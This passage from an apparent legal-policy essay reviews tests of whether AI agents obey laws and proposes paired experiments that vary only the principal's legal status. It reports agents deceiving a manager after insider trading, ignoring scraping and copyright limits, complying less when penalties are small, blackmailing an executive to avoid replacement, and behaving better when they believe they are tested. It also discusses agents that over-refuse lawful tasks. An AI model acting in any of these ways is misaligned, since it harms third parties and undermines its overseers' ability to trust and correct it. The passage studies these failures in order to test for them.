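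A developer's document describes how the developer wants its model to behave, but the model may behave differently. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

The best-known test of a status duty is from 2023. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a simulated job as a stock trader and a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 often traded on the tip and then hid its reason from its manager. Three years later, *Law at the Speed of AI* cites news coverage of the experiment when it warns that agents from different organizations might cooperate in insider trading. GPT-4 is now long out of date, so the result doesn't show whether current models would do the same. The newer tests on scraping and copyright don't show this either, because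 they concern different laws.

Those tests do show that agents may think little about the law unless someone raises it. *ScrapeBench* (2026) gave agents tasks that involved collecting content from websites whose terms of service, or instructions to automated visitors, prohibited it. When the prompts neither encouraged nor discouraged compliance, the agents respected the prohibitions less than 5 percent of the time. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) also found that agents tend to prioritize finishing the task over complying with US copyright law.

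Neither test involves a status duty. Copyright binds everyone, and so do many websites' terms, at least once a visitor accepts them. The results are therefore also a problem for the separate-helper view, because even a short list of general duties is useless if the agent doesn't consult it. The scraping figure is less alarming than it looks, because ignoring a website's instructions to automated visitors isn't always illegal, and a model that scrapes a shop's prices might still refuse to sell a patient's diagnosis.

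*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) comes closer to testing status duties, because it includes data protection and discrimination, where European law places many duties on organizations in particular positions. It gave models harmless-looking requests and checked whether the commands they sent to software tools would break EU law. The models did not act lawfully as reliably as an agent needs to. The test examined only single steps, so it couldn't catch an agent that broke the law by combining several innocent ones. Its results also come from 2025 models, which have since been replaced.

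An agent that has been told about a rule may still break it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested how agents behaved when a regulation conflicted with what a user wanted. They used three theories of why people obey the law: they fear the penalty, they accept the authority behind the rule, or the rule expresses what society expects. Each theory explained part of the agents' behavior. Under identical conditions, compliance rates differed by up to 46 percentage points between models. Some models treated the regulation as binding however the testers worded it, while others broke it when the penalty was low or when the text didn't sound like a command.

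Okamoto and colleagues conclude that writing a duty into an agent's standing instructions, as the hospital does, is not enough by itself to make the agent comply. An agent could complete the first four steps correctly and still fail at the fifth. Neither scores on standard tests nor developers' descriptions of the models' training predicted which models would comply, so the hospital should test the model it plans to use. It should also word its rules as commands, because a policy that says "staff are encouraged to obtain authorization" may be clear enough to a clerk who knows what her employer means but too weak for some models.

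Sensitivity to penalties is especially bad in an agent. A model that complies less when the fine is small treats the law much as an AI henchman would. This matters for status duties, many of which carry small penalties or penalties that courts rarely impose.

Reliability is a separate concern. Cheong and colleagues cite an evaluation of 14 leading agents, which found that 18 months of gains in accuracy had not brought similar gains in consistency. Agents often failed at tasks they had completed on other runs. The hospital's 90 percent could therefore mean that the agent always catches nine kinds of unlawful request and always misses the tenth, or that it misses each kind one time in ten. The first problem is easier to fix, because the hospital can find the tenth kind and block it. With the second, a request that the agent catches once may succeed when someone repeats it.

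A model may also comply more often when it recognizes that it is being tested, which would make its test results misleading. Hernandez Delgado calls this "performative compliance" in *The Law-Following AI Framework*. Her main evidence is a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models working as a company's email agent sometimes blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them. Claude Opus 4 did so in 55 percent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it wrote that it was in a test. The model is old, and blackmail breaches a general duty rather than one inherited from the person the agent acts for, but a model could also keep information confidential more often when it thinks it is being tested.

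Hernandez Delgado proposes a benchmark that would measure how well models comply with the law and whether they stop complying when the context changes. She also wants monitoring after release. A hospital could, for example, compare a sample of the agent's real disclosures with its test results. If the agent refused 90 percent of unlawful requests in testing but only 60 percent after release, the hospital would know there was a problem, even if it didn't yet know the cause.

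### Changing only the principal

None of these results comes from an experiment that changes only the principal's status. That experiment is the most needed here, because an agent that refuses a suspicious request may be reacting to the subject rather than to its principal's duties. A model that refuses anything medical would refuse to send the patient list, but it would also refuse to help the woman who wants to tell her brother about their father.

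The experiment would use pairs of tasks with the same files, wording and tools. In one pair, the agent is asked to phone a debtor at six in the morning, either for a collection agency or for a shop collecting its own debts, in a state that lets creditors call at that hour. In another, it is asked to delete a critical comment from either a city's official page or the mayor's family page. A third could ask it to rank applicants by graduation year for a company with either 200 employees or twelve, in a state that adds nothing to federal law.

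The useful score is the difference between how often the agent refuses when its principal is bound by the duty and how often it refuses when its principal isn't. Suppose one model refuses 90 of 100 unlawful tasks and 85 of the matching lawful ones, while another refuses 80 and 5. A test that used only the unlawful tasks would rank the first model higher. But the difference is 75 points for the second model and only 5 for the first, whose refusals therefore barely depend on whom it works for.

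Further versions of the test could show which step goes wrong. The testers could state the principal's status in the instructions, leave it for the agent to find on a letterhead, or have the user lie about it. If a model does well in the first version and badly in the second, better evidence of status from a registry or a careful set-up would help. If it still fails when the instructions state both the status and the rule, it has the problem that Okamoto and colleagues found, and more information won't help.

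The right score depends on which view the designer holds. An agent built on the separate-helper view should treat most of the pairs alike, so a difference near zero would be a success if the agent also refused few lawful tasks. To distinguish the other two views, the testers could tell a records agent to delete old emails, first for a hospital that a former patient is suing and then for one that nobody is suing. Only the extension view clearly requires the agent to treat the two hospitals differently.
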